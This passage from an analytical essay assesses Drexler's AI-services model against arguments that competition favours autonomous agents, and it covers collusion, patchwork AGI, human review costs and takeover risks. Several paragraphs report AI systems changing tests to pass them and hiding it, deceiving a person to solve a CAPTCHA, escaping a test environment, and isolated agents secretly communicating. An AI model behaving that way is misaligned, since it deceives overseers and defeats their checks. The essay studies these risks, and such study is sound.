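| Quality | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 15 |

The services rank the suppliers as before, but the group's preferences no longer form a circle, because total scores can always be put in order. The group now behaves like a single agent that maximises the total score.

Drexler is still right that there's no standard way to combine the scores. If the coordinator counts delivery twice, *y* wins with 26 points, but if it counts quality twice, *z* wins with 25. The services' preferences don't determine which weights are correct, so the coordinator's designer has to make an arbitrary choice, though not a difficult one.

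The coordinator could also keep the majority vote and choose the order of the votes. If the services compare *x* with *y* first, *x* wins and then loses to *z*. If they start with *y* and *z*, the final winner is *x*. If they start with *x* and *z*, it is *y*. A coordinator that favours one supplier can therefore always make that supplier win without changing any votes.

Drexler expects fully developed services to include one that coordinates the others and gives clients a seamless interface to them. The whole system would then behave much as people imagine an aligned AGI agent would. A client who uses only this interface no longer chooses between competing services. The coordinator could still have a bounded job, such as finding the best supplier for a particular order. If someone gives it an ongoing goal instead, the varied preferences of the services it coordinates offer little protection.

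A system can also do a lot of harm while falling well short of the consistent, ideal agent that the theorem about utility functions describes. A parliament, for example, may vote for budget A over B, B over C, and C over A, and still send an army abroad.

### Agency that nobody planned

Drexler accepted that agents could emerge by accident. Evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems, so he concluded that unintended agent-like behaviour in AI systems "must be a real concern". He expected harmful interactions between services to be routine, giving researchers plenty of experience with them before they faced anything like an AGI agent. That is reassuring if early failures resemble later ones. Researchers would learn something about feedback between programs from two pricing programs that push each other's prices up, but probably not much about services that jointly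 hide what they are doing.

Systems have to cooperate to hide something jointly, and Drexler listed conditions that make such collusion harder. It is harder among many different systems that each make a single decision, mostly out of sight of the others, when one defector is enough to ruin the plan. The opposite conditions make it easier. He thought developers would choose the conditions that hinder collusion anyway, because a developer who wants good answers will use several competing systems to propose them and several others to criticise them, and will run fixed copies that don't remember earlier problems.

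Some simple arithmetic shows why differences between the critics matter so much. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. If ten critics succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is

*1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%*

If all ten are copies of one model and always fail on the same answers, the chance stays at 30%. Real systems would fall between the two cases, but closer to this one if they all run on a few general models. Drexler also lists lasting memory and shared communication channels as factors that would make collusion easier.

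Operators may also be wrong about which systems can communicate with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and acted jointly for several days. A shared goal that lasts only as long as the task can be enough for this kind of joint action, even if people haven't installed a coordinator.

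### General ability spread across many systems

A network of AI systems could also become generally capable before any of its members does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), and credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea. In their example, an agent asked for a financial report has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run the calculations, then combines the results. The group can write the report even if none of its members could do so alone.

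Tomašev and colleagues describe two forms such a network could take. The systems could form a group agent, like a company, that acts as a unit and may have different aims from its members. Or they could interact in a market, where each follows its own incentives and prices coordinate the work. Without a common goal, a market can achieve things that no participant could achieve alone or even understand. Drexler's model is much closer to the market. A patchwork with general abilities could therefore confirm what he said about intelligence but leave open whether he was right about agency.

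Members of the network need ways to find and use each other's skills. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, common standards for connecting AI systems to tools and to each other, already provide some of this. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could build up slowly as more skills become available, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the program that hands out tasks, to coordinate existing skills. They think general ability could also arise without a central orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy skills directly from each other.

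People might be part of the patchwork too. If the network sets its own objectives and pays human experts only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This reverses Drexler's model, in which people set the objectives and AI systems deliver bounded results. The list of tasks could look the same in both cases, so you couldn't tell from it whether people or the network set the objectives.

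A patchwork AGI might be hard to detect because there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems their members can't solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of systems that exchange a lot of information. These signs would be better evidence of ability than of agency, since a busy market would also show many of them. Detecting an agent would also require checking whether the network keeps working towards something when no client has asked it to. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the patchwork hypothesis and describes a related gap between checking that each agent is safe and having assurance about the whole system.

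The patchwork hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Financial analysis is a favourable example, because teams of agents gained more on it than on any other work Kim and colleagues tested. The hypothesis also relies partly on single models having patchy abilities and struggling with long tasks, but single models have improved a great deal since December 2025.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say the picture of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood, as when a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without grasping what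 they did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even larger numbers of AI agents.

Evans and colleagues also see social organisation inside individual models. They say that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate between several points of view when they work on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers made this behaviour more common, and deliberately encouraging the debate helped confirm that it improved accuracy. Agents can do the same on a larger scale by starting copies of themselves, giving each copy part of the problem and combining the results.

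This is good evidence that intelligence can come from many interacting parts, but it isn't evidence against a unified agent, because a system with many parts and points of view can still pursue one aim. A model that debates with itself still gives one answer. An agent that splits into a hundred copies and recombines their work can keep one goal throughout by giving it to the copies as their instructions. Evans and colleagues note that a company or a state acts with a collective agency that no individual member fully controls.

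### Is an assembled agent the unified agent?

Suppose the raincoat seller had superhuman services instead of modest ones, and an open-ended goal instead of the hundred coats. It would then have general abilities, make plans and act as a unit, so it would fit the description of a unified agent fairly well. Unlike Drexler's AGI agent, it wouldn't rewrite itself. But it could plan to order a better planner from a service that builds services, and the scaffold could start using the new planner in the next round.

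Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call such a system an AGI agent. As he understood it, Drexler used the term for a system trained as a whole, so that all its intelligence serves one goal and nobody can look inside or change that goal. The assembled agent has separate parts, so its owner can replace the planner, read the notes or rewrite the goal without the planner's cooperation. This is an advantage over the classic agent, as long as the owner keeps control of the scaffold.

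The gaps may not last. Another participant in the discussion of Shah's review suggested that services could send information about their errors back to the services they depend on, so that developers could train the whole network together. Shah expected this to improve performance but make the exchanges between services harder for people to read. If developers linked one pair of services at a time in this way, the result would gradually approach the opaque agent Drexler had in mind, although it began as separate services.

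Replaceable parts can also help the agent keep running. If one company withdraws its planner, the scaffold can switch to another company's. Evans and colleagues point out that a courtroom works because the roles of judge and attorney are well defined, whoever fills them. An assembled agent could survive losing any one service for the same reason. To stop it, someone would have to reach the scaffold and the memory, which are ordinary files that are easy to copy.

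A more important difference is that an assembled agent has rivals, whereas the agent in the takeover scenario gets ahead because nobody else has anything comparable. An assembled agent uses services that others may also be able to hire, so it starts with roughly the same abilities as they have. Shah thought this was why Drexler wasn't more worried about agents built from services. The critic wasn't satisfied and asked why, in that case, Drexler had discussed special defences against these agents at such length.

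An agent built from services anyone can buy faces many rivals with similar abilities, but a company that keeps the best services to itself could build an agent with no equal outside the company. Only the company could replace that agent's parts.

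## Whether competition rewards autonomous agents

An owner who can use a short loop to turn bounded services into an agent can just as easily cap the agent's spending and read its plans before it acts. But reading plans takes time, and a spending cap sometimes blocks a profitable deal. If firms and armies that drop such limits regularly beat those that keep them, bounded services could be rare even if they are feasible and safe.

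### Gwern's case against tools

The best-known argument that competition rewards autonomous agents is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen was answering a proposal that Holden Karnofsky made in the early 2010s. Karnofsky had noticed that most software calculates the best option and then displays it. Google Maps, for example, finds the route that scores best and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. A *tool AI* works the same way, while an agent carries out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

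Gwern gave two reasons why agents would outcompete tools. Agents are worth more to their owners because they act without waiting for people. They also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose actions can also choose what to learn from and what to compute.

Drexler's services aren't quite tools in this sense. He counts a self-driving car as a service, even though its passenger doesn't approve each turn. Gwern could therefore be right about tools and the services model could still hold, provided competition doesn't also remove the bounds on a service's task, resources and time.

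### How much a person slows things down

Suppose a program takes ten seconds to reach a decision and a person takes another ten to approve it. Amdahl's law gives the gain from removing the person, and the gain grows as the program improves:

| Program's time | Total with approval | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 times |
| 1 second | 11 seconds | 11 times |
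| 0.1 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 101 times |

The person's speed is the same in every row. Gwern adds that an owner may accept a machine that is worse than the person in many ways if it is much faster or cheaper.

His main example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. No firm can involve many people in these trades and stay profitable, so when something goes wrong, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital, losses may mount before people understand the problem. Regulators thought that trading programs without human supervision had contributed to the fall in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, although others credit such programs with the quick recovery.

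A reader of Gwern's essay who worked in the industry agreed that it uses some of the most autonomous AI systems anywhere, but said that firms tightly constrain what these systems can do. He saw many levels of autonomy between a program that only gives advice and one that pursues a goal by any means, and he expected autonomy to increase smoothly as systems proved capable and safe. The need for speed is a good reason to let a program place its own orders, but that reason doesn't extend to letting it open bank accounts.

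People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the program and picked from its suggestions. From about 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings. Chess is a favourable case for machines because the rules never change and everyone agrees who won, whereas a hospital would find it harder to establish that its doctors were making results worse.

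Human control can also weaken while people formally keep it. Drivers who always follow directions get worse at noticing bad ones. The United States Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough drone pilots, and Gwern saw signs that the workload was leading pilots to approve decisions without really checking them. By 2019, he says, the Pentagon had gone from promising in its papers never to use fully autonomous drones to discussing weapons that people could audit afterwards.

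### Choosing what to learn from

The second, more ambitious half of Gwern's argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose not to act. It therefore performs at least as well as a tool, and better if acting ever helps. He grants that this assumes enough training for the agent to learn when not to act.

A chemist's problem shows how choice can help. A compound breaks down above a certain temperature, and the chemist's oven has 1,024 settings. A program that picks its own experiments tries the middle setting first. If the compound survives, the answer lies in the upper half, otherwise in the lower half, and each further experiment halves what remains. Ten experiments are enough. A program that has to learn from settings somebody else picked at random may need around a thousand to find the exact temperature. In simple problems like this one, the data needed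 to bring the error down to *ε* falls

*from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε)*

For an error of one in a million, that means about 20 experiments instead of a million. Gains in real research are usually much smaller. Gwern cites improvements of 50% or more for experiments that adapt to their early results.

He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A neural network can focus on part of its input and spend longer on hard questions. A training program can select the most informative examples or adjust how much the network changes at each step, and other programs can design the network itself. A robot can try a grip and, if it fails, try a better one, whereas a dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips.

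Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then played against itself and explored positions that never came up in human games. Self-play took it from professional level to superhuman. Records of expert behaviour also lack the worst mistakes, because experts avoid them, so a system trained only on those records may behave strangely when something unusual happens.

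One critic replied that prediction on fixed data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He thinks a large predictive model supplies most of the intelligence, and agents are specialised products built on top of it. Language models give this view considerable support, since most of what they know comes from predicting text. But OpenAI's o3 got much better at programming contests partly by learning to check its own programs, which is the kind of choice about computation that Gwern had in mind. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

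A program can make all these choices within a bounded job. The chemist's program picks ten experiments and stops, and the reader from the trading industry pointed out that choosing training examples is very far from full autonomy. Rohin Shah noted that Drexler's services can make such choices for one another. He still agreed with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. Those gains would favour integrated systems, but such systems need not have long-term goals.

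### Where planning is useful

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith asked which kinds of agency people have reason to build, focusing on two properties. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that the model is broad enough to include the ways of gaining and using real power. A system can have both without rewriting itself or having an unlimited goal.

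He counted something as an incentive even if nobody wants agency for its own sake. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. He saw three ways this could happen with AI:

- Planning and strategic awareness are useful for the task.
- Training a general planner and adapting it is the cheapest way to automate many tasks, especially those with little data.
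- These properties appear as a byproduct of training, perhaps without the developers noticing.

Carlsmith gave the most weight to usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve predicting where different actions would lead and choosing among them. Planning may help even a system that only answers questions, because it has to decide what data to gather and which line of reasoning to pursue. He concluded that there will be a lot of work AI can't do if it can't plan.

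He qualified this argument. Translation and protein classification didn't seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. Developers could also avoid building planners because they fear dangerous systems or are concerned that planners might deserve moral consideration. He thought people had a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine would need. For instance, the self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it.

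Planning can also come from several systems working together. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates the work of its chief executive. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings, though none of them does so alone. A person could judge the plans in place of the third system, but Carlsmith thought it plausible that companies would feel pressure to replace that person as the other systems got faster.

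Carlsmith observes in a footnote that many of Drexler's arguments against agents concern self-improving or unbounded ones, which Carlsmith wasn't writing about. This explains much of the apparent disagreement. Even if Drexler is right that nobody needs an unbounded agent, companies could still want planners that understand how power works. Carlsmith wrote that he would be substantially comforted to learn that such planners weren't uniquely useful.

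### Long tasks and persistence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think agency comes with competence. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that longer tasks require more initiative, and they point to METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. They also say AI systems tend to get "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective.

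Soares has explained this with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. In this "behaviourist" sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Long tasks in the real world are full of obstacles, so a system that can complete them will probably want something in this sense. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, applies similar reasoning to evolution. A wasp can deal with more kinds of problem than a thermostat, especially where it learns from experience, which helps explain why evolution keeps producing animals that behave as though they want things.

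Examples from real models date from 2023 to 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and how GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by claiming to be visually impaired. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or changing the tests. Users reported that it hid some of this, and Anthropic's engineers hadn't asked for any of it.

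In the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but he thought Soares was overstating the connection with long tasks. One example was writing a story with foreshadowing, which seems to require steering towards a distant end. Christiano saw nothing especially hard in the steps involved, since a writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and then write the story with hints of the event.

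The behaviourist definition of wanting leaves open how long the wanting lasts. A self-driving car that finds its way round a closed road wants to reach the station, and it stops wanting this when it gets there. In Soares's terms, o1 wanted to complete a test. Buyers have good reason to pay for persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use. A persistent agent may well find its way around a safeguard too, which is a serious problem, but it can happen within a bounded job.

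The harder issue is whether training an agent on thousands of jobs gives it a drive that persists after the jobs are done. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers grow AI systems through training and don't design them piece by piece, so they can't make a system docile just by wanting it to be. If that's right, buyers' preferences matter less, because a company could order an agent for bounded work and get one with goals of its own, as in Carlsmith's third way.

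### An agent whose job is to make money

Some buyers might want an agent that pursues an open-ended goal. One critic of Drexler argued that an agent told to earn money, with little or no supervision, would be enormously valuable to its owner. He thought services could meet every need of the productive economy, but not the needs of an individual who just wants more money.

Much of that value would come from finding the work. Suppose 1,000 small online jobs a day each bring in $5, and the owner needs five minutes to find and describe each one. If the owner's time is worth $100 an hour, those five minutes cost more than $8, so none of the jobs is worth giving to an ordinary service. An agent that finds the jobs by itself would earn $5,000 a day.

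But the agent doesn't need an unlimited run to do this. The owner could give it $10,000 and a month, after which it stops and reports. The monthly check might take an hour and cost $100, while the month brings in $150,000. The agent's task would still be open-ended, but its resources and time would again be limited, at almost no cost.

Bounds on an agent's methods might cost its owner more. The critic had in mind an economy that rewards *rent-seeking*, meaning acquiring existing wealth instead of producing more. An agent that manipulates people or exploits loopholes may earn more than a scrupulous one, and its owner gets the profit while others bear most of the harm. This is quite a strong argument for open-ended agents, because they only need to be better for their owners.

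Another critic raised the extreme case, in which building an AGI quickly could let someone take over the world before others had prepared. That prospect alone would be a compelling motive to build one. Shah suspected Drexler would answer that the motive would be weaker if everyone else had services nearly as capable.

### What Drexler thinks an AGI agent would add

Drexler replied that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or disarming an opponent, and care how well it does this and what it costs. No single job needs every ability, so he argued that a buyer gains nothing by combining them all in one agent and loses the chance to have separate systems check each other. He concluded that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare don't in themselves call for AGI agents.

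Drexler did expect that scientific curiosity and the old ambition to build something like a human mind would encourage people to make autonomous agents. In 2023 he added two more bad reasons, institutional inertia and bragging rights.

Drexler's case is strongest against self-modification. A participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that a weapon that keeps rewriting itself would fail an army's acceptance tests, because the system delivered might no longer be the one tested. A company buying accounting software has the same problem. But Drexler's AGI agent combines general ability, an open-ended goal and self-modification, and buyers could want the first two without the third. A general model with a standing instruction to make money and no ability to alter itself would avoid his strongest objection.

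### What human checking costs

Peter McCluskey tested Drexler's model on cancer research. Drexler had discussed a similar example from Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler answered that nobody would treat biomedical research as one task. Different systems would model cells, design experiments and manage projects, while people oversaw spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. The law already requires oversight of much of this work.

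McCluskey thought that having people check the subtasks would delay a cancer cure, "maybe by hours, maybe by months", compared with using an agent that needed no checking. He expected most people to accept the delay as reasonable in exchange for lower risk. He couldn't think of a realistic case where delay would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

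A two-month delay adds less than 2% to a ten-year research programme. But if the disease being studied kills 1,000 people a day, someone will point out that the delay also means about 60,000 deaths.

A simple rule shows when a firm saves money by dropping a check:

*drop review if delay cost + reviewer cost > added error probability × loss*

The added error probability is the chance of an error that the review would have prevented. Suppose a review takes two hours, each hour of delay costs the firm $1,000, and the reviewer costs $100 an hour. The review then costs $2,200. If dropping it adds a 0.1% chance of an error, the break-even loss is $2.2 million.

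| Possible loss | Share the firm bears | Expected cost to the firm of dropping review | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | All | $1,000 | Drop review |
| $100 million | All | $100,000 | Keep review |
| $100 million | 1% | $1,000 | Drop review |

In the last row, the firm gains $1,200 and everyone else bears an expected loss of $99,000. Making the firm bear more than 2.2% of the loss would reverse its decision. So the firm's choice can depend more on liability law than on how good the AI is.

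The 0.1% assumes that the system makes a serious error 1% of the time and the reviewer catches a tenth of those errors, so dropping review adds 0.1%. A better system lowers the error rate, and past some point even a firm that bears the whole loss should stop checking. But an inattentive reviewer lowers the share of errors caught. If she catches only one in 500, dropping her adds just 0.002%. Her review is then worth so little that the firm saves money by letting her go even with $100 million at stake, although the system is as dangerous as before.

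Nobody can measure these probabilities well for a disaster that has never happened, and a firm that relies on its own record will probably estimate them at zero.

A race raises the cost of delay. Suppose the first company to find a cure earns $10 billion, and a two-month delay raises a company's chance of losing the race by five percentage points. The delay then costs it $500 million. With the same 0.1%, the company would keep the review only if the possible loss exceeded $500 billion. Legal requirements help because they apply to every company in the race, so a company doesn't fall behind by complying.

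### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand some decisions to machines. He calls these decisions tactical and includes guiding missiles and trading shares, where waiting for a person to decide means losing to a faster competitor. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and vaguer standards of success. In terms of the rule, delaying a tactical decision does a lot of harm and the loss is often small, while the reverse is true of strategic decisions.

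Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions. Ten could each lose it $100 million, and the other 990 could each lose it $1 million. Reviewing the ten costs $22,000 and prevents an expected $1 million of losses. Reviewing the other 990 costs almost $2.2 million and prevents an expected $990,000. A firm that pays for review only when it prevents more in expected losses than it costs will automate the small decisions and keep people on the large ones, as Drexler expects.

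Drexler also argued that people don't have to give up control to benefit from a machine's judgment, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A person can pick one quickly if necessary, even by gut feeling. People can also plan very fast responses in advance. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes. Drexler thought that surprises requiring an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed would be rare. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out.

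This is persuasive for a single decision that everyone recognises as large, but many small decisions can add up to a large one. If a trading program places 1,000 orders that each risk $1 million, and the same faulty rule produces all of them, the firm is risking $1 billion without having made a strategic decision.

The person who chooses also depends on whoever writes the list of options. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a system's summary might leave out an important drawback or put the proposal in the most attractive light. Drexler saw this danger and had a partial solution. If developers train an adviser to get results, it will optimise

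*chance that the client follows the advice × benefit if the client follows it*

If advice is scored by its average benefit to clients, persuasive advice can outscore better advice. Honest advice worth $100,000 that a client follows half the time scores $50,000, while worse advice worth $70,000 scores $63,000 if it is presented so well that the client follows it 90% of the time. Drexler proposed scoring advice only by how much it would benefit a client who followed it, so that persuasiveness wouldn't raise the score. But he conceded that developers who compete for customers have the opposite incentive, because appealing advice sells. People could keep the formal right to decide but lose much of their influence over the decision.

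War is the hardest case for the services model. One critic described fighting as a race to complete a cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. He thought a single agent with the whole picture would do this faster than a group of services supervised by people, and would respond more coherently on several fronts. Another participant went further, arguing that if an enemy gains an advantage by automating slightly more than you do, you need to be able to automate at least as much, and that the end point is an army without people.

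A third participant replied that officers don't want the smartest robot dog and would prefer swarms of cheap, mass-produced drones. That may be true of weapons, but the original argument was about command. The critic thought that delay mattered less in psychological warfare, which moves slowly. In the fastest fighting, such as missile defence, Drexler already assigns the decision to a machine. He and the critic disagree mainly about how much of a war moves that fast.

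### What developers and buyers have done

AI companies clearly expect agents to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares collected statements from 2025. That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" within months. Microsoft announced an "age of AI agents" at its developer conference, and Google showed a feature that lets an agent plan tasks for itself after a user demonstrates a similar one once.

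Announcements are weak evidence of what customers do. The companies' own heavy use of coding agents is better evidence. Gwern gives the older example of YouTube, which used to predict which video a viewer would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning. He predicted that systems that act would replace systems that only advise, and this has held up well, at least in software.

Most of the agents in these examples still have bounded jobs. A coding agent finishes the request it gets, Google's agent repeats a kind of task that someone has shown it, and even the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a deadline and a fixed budget. Drexler expected this kind of agent. YouTube's recommender fits less well because its job of encouraging viewing never ends, but its actions are limited to choosing videos.

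The rule for dropping review suggests why companies might slow down. After an incident like the one METR investigated, in which supposedly isolated agents acted together, a developer has to assume a higher probability of error and perhaps a larger share of the loss. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thought the pressure to adopt them would always exist.

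Developers with the least to lose may be the ones who give AI systems open-ended goals. McCluskey expected large developers to be satisfied with the progress that services allowed, so even moderate concern about risk would deter them from anything more dangerous. A poorly funded start-up or a lone programmer might be more willing to take that risk. Neither could train a leading model, but they could rent one and give it an open-ended goal.

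Personal assistants could become agents more gradually. McCluskey noted that the makers of Siri and Alexa had some incentive to build in goals that extend well into the future, so that the assistants could adapt better to each customer. He could imagine this fitting the services model, but he could also imagine the assistants becoming much more like agents. A customer might, for example, give an assistant a goal with no end date, such as keeping the household's bills low, instead of ordering a single service, such as finding a cheaper electricity contract.

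## What can go wrong while services grow fast and no unified agent exists

A household assistant with a bounded job can still do harm, for instance by steering its owner towards whichever electricity company pays its maker the most. Drexler's report has a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Most of these risks come from what people ask services to do, or from the effects of millions of people using them at once.

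### Drexler's list of risks

The risk closest to the takeover scenario is that someone uses services to build a dangerous agent, which takes fairly little work once the services exist. Drexler classed this as a risk from "bad actors", reasoning that if developing safely barely reduces speed or quality, anyone who builds something unsafe is choosing to. This is a little too simple, because an owner who removes a spending cap to close a deal isn't a bad actor in the usual sense but may end up with the same dangerous agent.

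Criminals can also use services directly. A service could design a new poison for a client while staying within its bounds on task, resources and time, because those bounds only keep a system from doing more than its client asked. Drexler expected advanced services to help with detection and defence too. For example, he suggested that developers could monitor which areas of knowledge a system draws on, so that work on neurotoxins for delivery in food might trigger a warning.

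Services can cause disruption even when nobody intends harm. Drexler wrote that "one person's service may be another person's threat", whether to their job, their business, their privacy or their country's military security. A company that automates bookkeeping sells its customers something useful and puts bookkeepers out of work. Both groups have legitimate interests, so making the software safer wouldn't settle the conflict.

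Services can also harm the people who enjoy them. In 2019, companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and to make messages appealing whether or not they were true. Drexler saw enormous scope for more capable systems to "please the people they harm". Any restriction would have to overrule people's own choices, and he called the policy questions potentially intractable.

### Ordinary risks, sooner and in sharper form

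All of these problems except the dangerous agent exist today. Drexler listed unpredictable failures, adversarial manipulation, criminal use, destabilising military applications and economic disruption, and warned that automated research would probably bring them "more swiftly than expected, and perhaps in more acute forms".

Fast growth makes a problem worse when people need a fixed amount of time to deal with it. Suppose investigators need a year to find out why a type of AI system fails. If developers release a new generation every two years, they can use the finding to fix the next one. But if they release one every three months, four more generations will be in use before anyone understands the fault, and each may be doing more important work than the last.

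Fast capability growth weakens Drexler's reassurance that researchers will have plenty of experience with small failures before they face large ones. Drexler pointed out that small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did. But engineers learned from those early crashes because they had time to study the wreckage before they built bigger planes. AI tools could also speed up investigations, though they would do less to speed up the court cases or new laws that follow.

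Drexler thought extreme risks, such as a dangerous autonomous agent, might be relatively avoidable. He added that they, too, could arise sooner than people expected.

### Human error and rapid change

Wei Dai, the longtime AI safety writer who asked Shah why nobody would assemble an AGI straight away, thought this picture left too much to other people. In his preface, Drexler described what AI systems might choose to do as a relatively tractable question, which leaves the question of what people will choose to do with them. Dai preferred to ask how to design the combination of people and AI to minimize total risk.

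His question covers honest mistakes as well as misuse. Machine learning researchers use the term *distributional shift* for when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on, which may make it fail in strange ways. Dai argued that AI would by default put people in the same position, because it changes their circumstances so quickly. A parliament may regulate a new technology sensibly with 20 years to get used to it, but could easily make mistakes if 20 such technologies arrived in a year, even if everyone involved meant well and every service worked as designed.

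Dai complained that Drexler had given such problems three short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages. He also worried that developers might tell themselves that they were only building a service, that somebody would build it anyway, and that it was someone else's job to think about what people did with it.

Shah was more hopeful, because people could build services to help with this too. One might estimate how disruptive a new technology would be, and another might look for blind spots in a decision. Dai asked how anyone would build them, and Shah had no detailed answer. There is little data on how societies react to technologies that don't exist yet, and a narrow system could easily miss whatever was new about the situation. A system with good general judgment might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many risky inventions.

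The exchange led Dai to worry more broadly about the order in which services will arrive. Inventing a weapon is largely a technical problem, whereas deciding what the world should do about it takes general reasoning. If services that solve technical problems come earlier, a world of services is quite unsafe even without a unified agent. Ngo thought this was a good point. The research described earlier gives it some support. AlphaEvolve does well where software can score the answer, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly on questions that called for judgment. Dai thought the order was very hard to predict and wanted wide error bars on any claim that a services world would be safe or unsafe.

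### A decisive lead in human hands

Services could also give a small group of people power over everyone else. Drexler named several advantages that grow as research becomes automated: private sets of tools, systems that work together, and the large resources of big companies. The faster the tools improve, the more a head start is worth. If two companies improve at the same rate and one is ahead, then

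*leader's advantage = 2^(head start / doubling time)*

For a head start of six months, this gives:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The second company is six months behind in every row. It can still compete at the slowest rate but is far outclassed at the fastest, even though neither company has built a unified agent. The formula assumes that the follower can't shorten the head start by copying or stealing the leader's results. Following Bostrom, Drexler listed areas where a large gap could be decisive, including economic production, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation.

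A human owner is less alien than a runaway machine, since people grow old and most want other people around. But services that reliably do exactly what their client asks would remove one of the main checks on rulers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse orders, and if the government does too much harm to the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

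The same problem arises with weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says human control helped avoid a worldwide nuclear war because people could disobey, and asks whether military AI would still allow that. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons, even though this would seem to help the adversaries.

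Drexler left open whether concentrating strong abilities in one place is good or bad for safety. Concentrated abilities may be easier to control, but dividing complementary abilities among organisations could make the organisations depend on each other and let them see more of each other's work. If one designed chips and another developed training methods, for example, neither could get far ahead alone. His model is compatible with either arrangement, so the choice between them is political.

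### Losing influence with nobody to blame

People as a whole can lose control even when services are spread among many owners. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes this danger. In its main example, companies automate their management step by step because automated companies outcompete the others, and the automated companies trade more and more with each other. Eventually people can no longer follow or stop what the companies are doing, although nobody planned this. Removing one company wouldn't help much, because another would take its place.

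Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and government. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people. People exert some influence deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company. The rest is a side effect of being useful, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The paper reports that about 60% of US economic output has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work, most of that money will go elsewhere unless governments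 redistribute it on an unprecedented scale.

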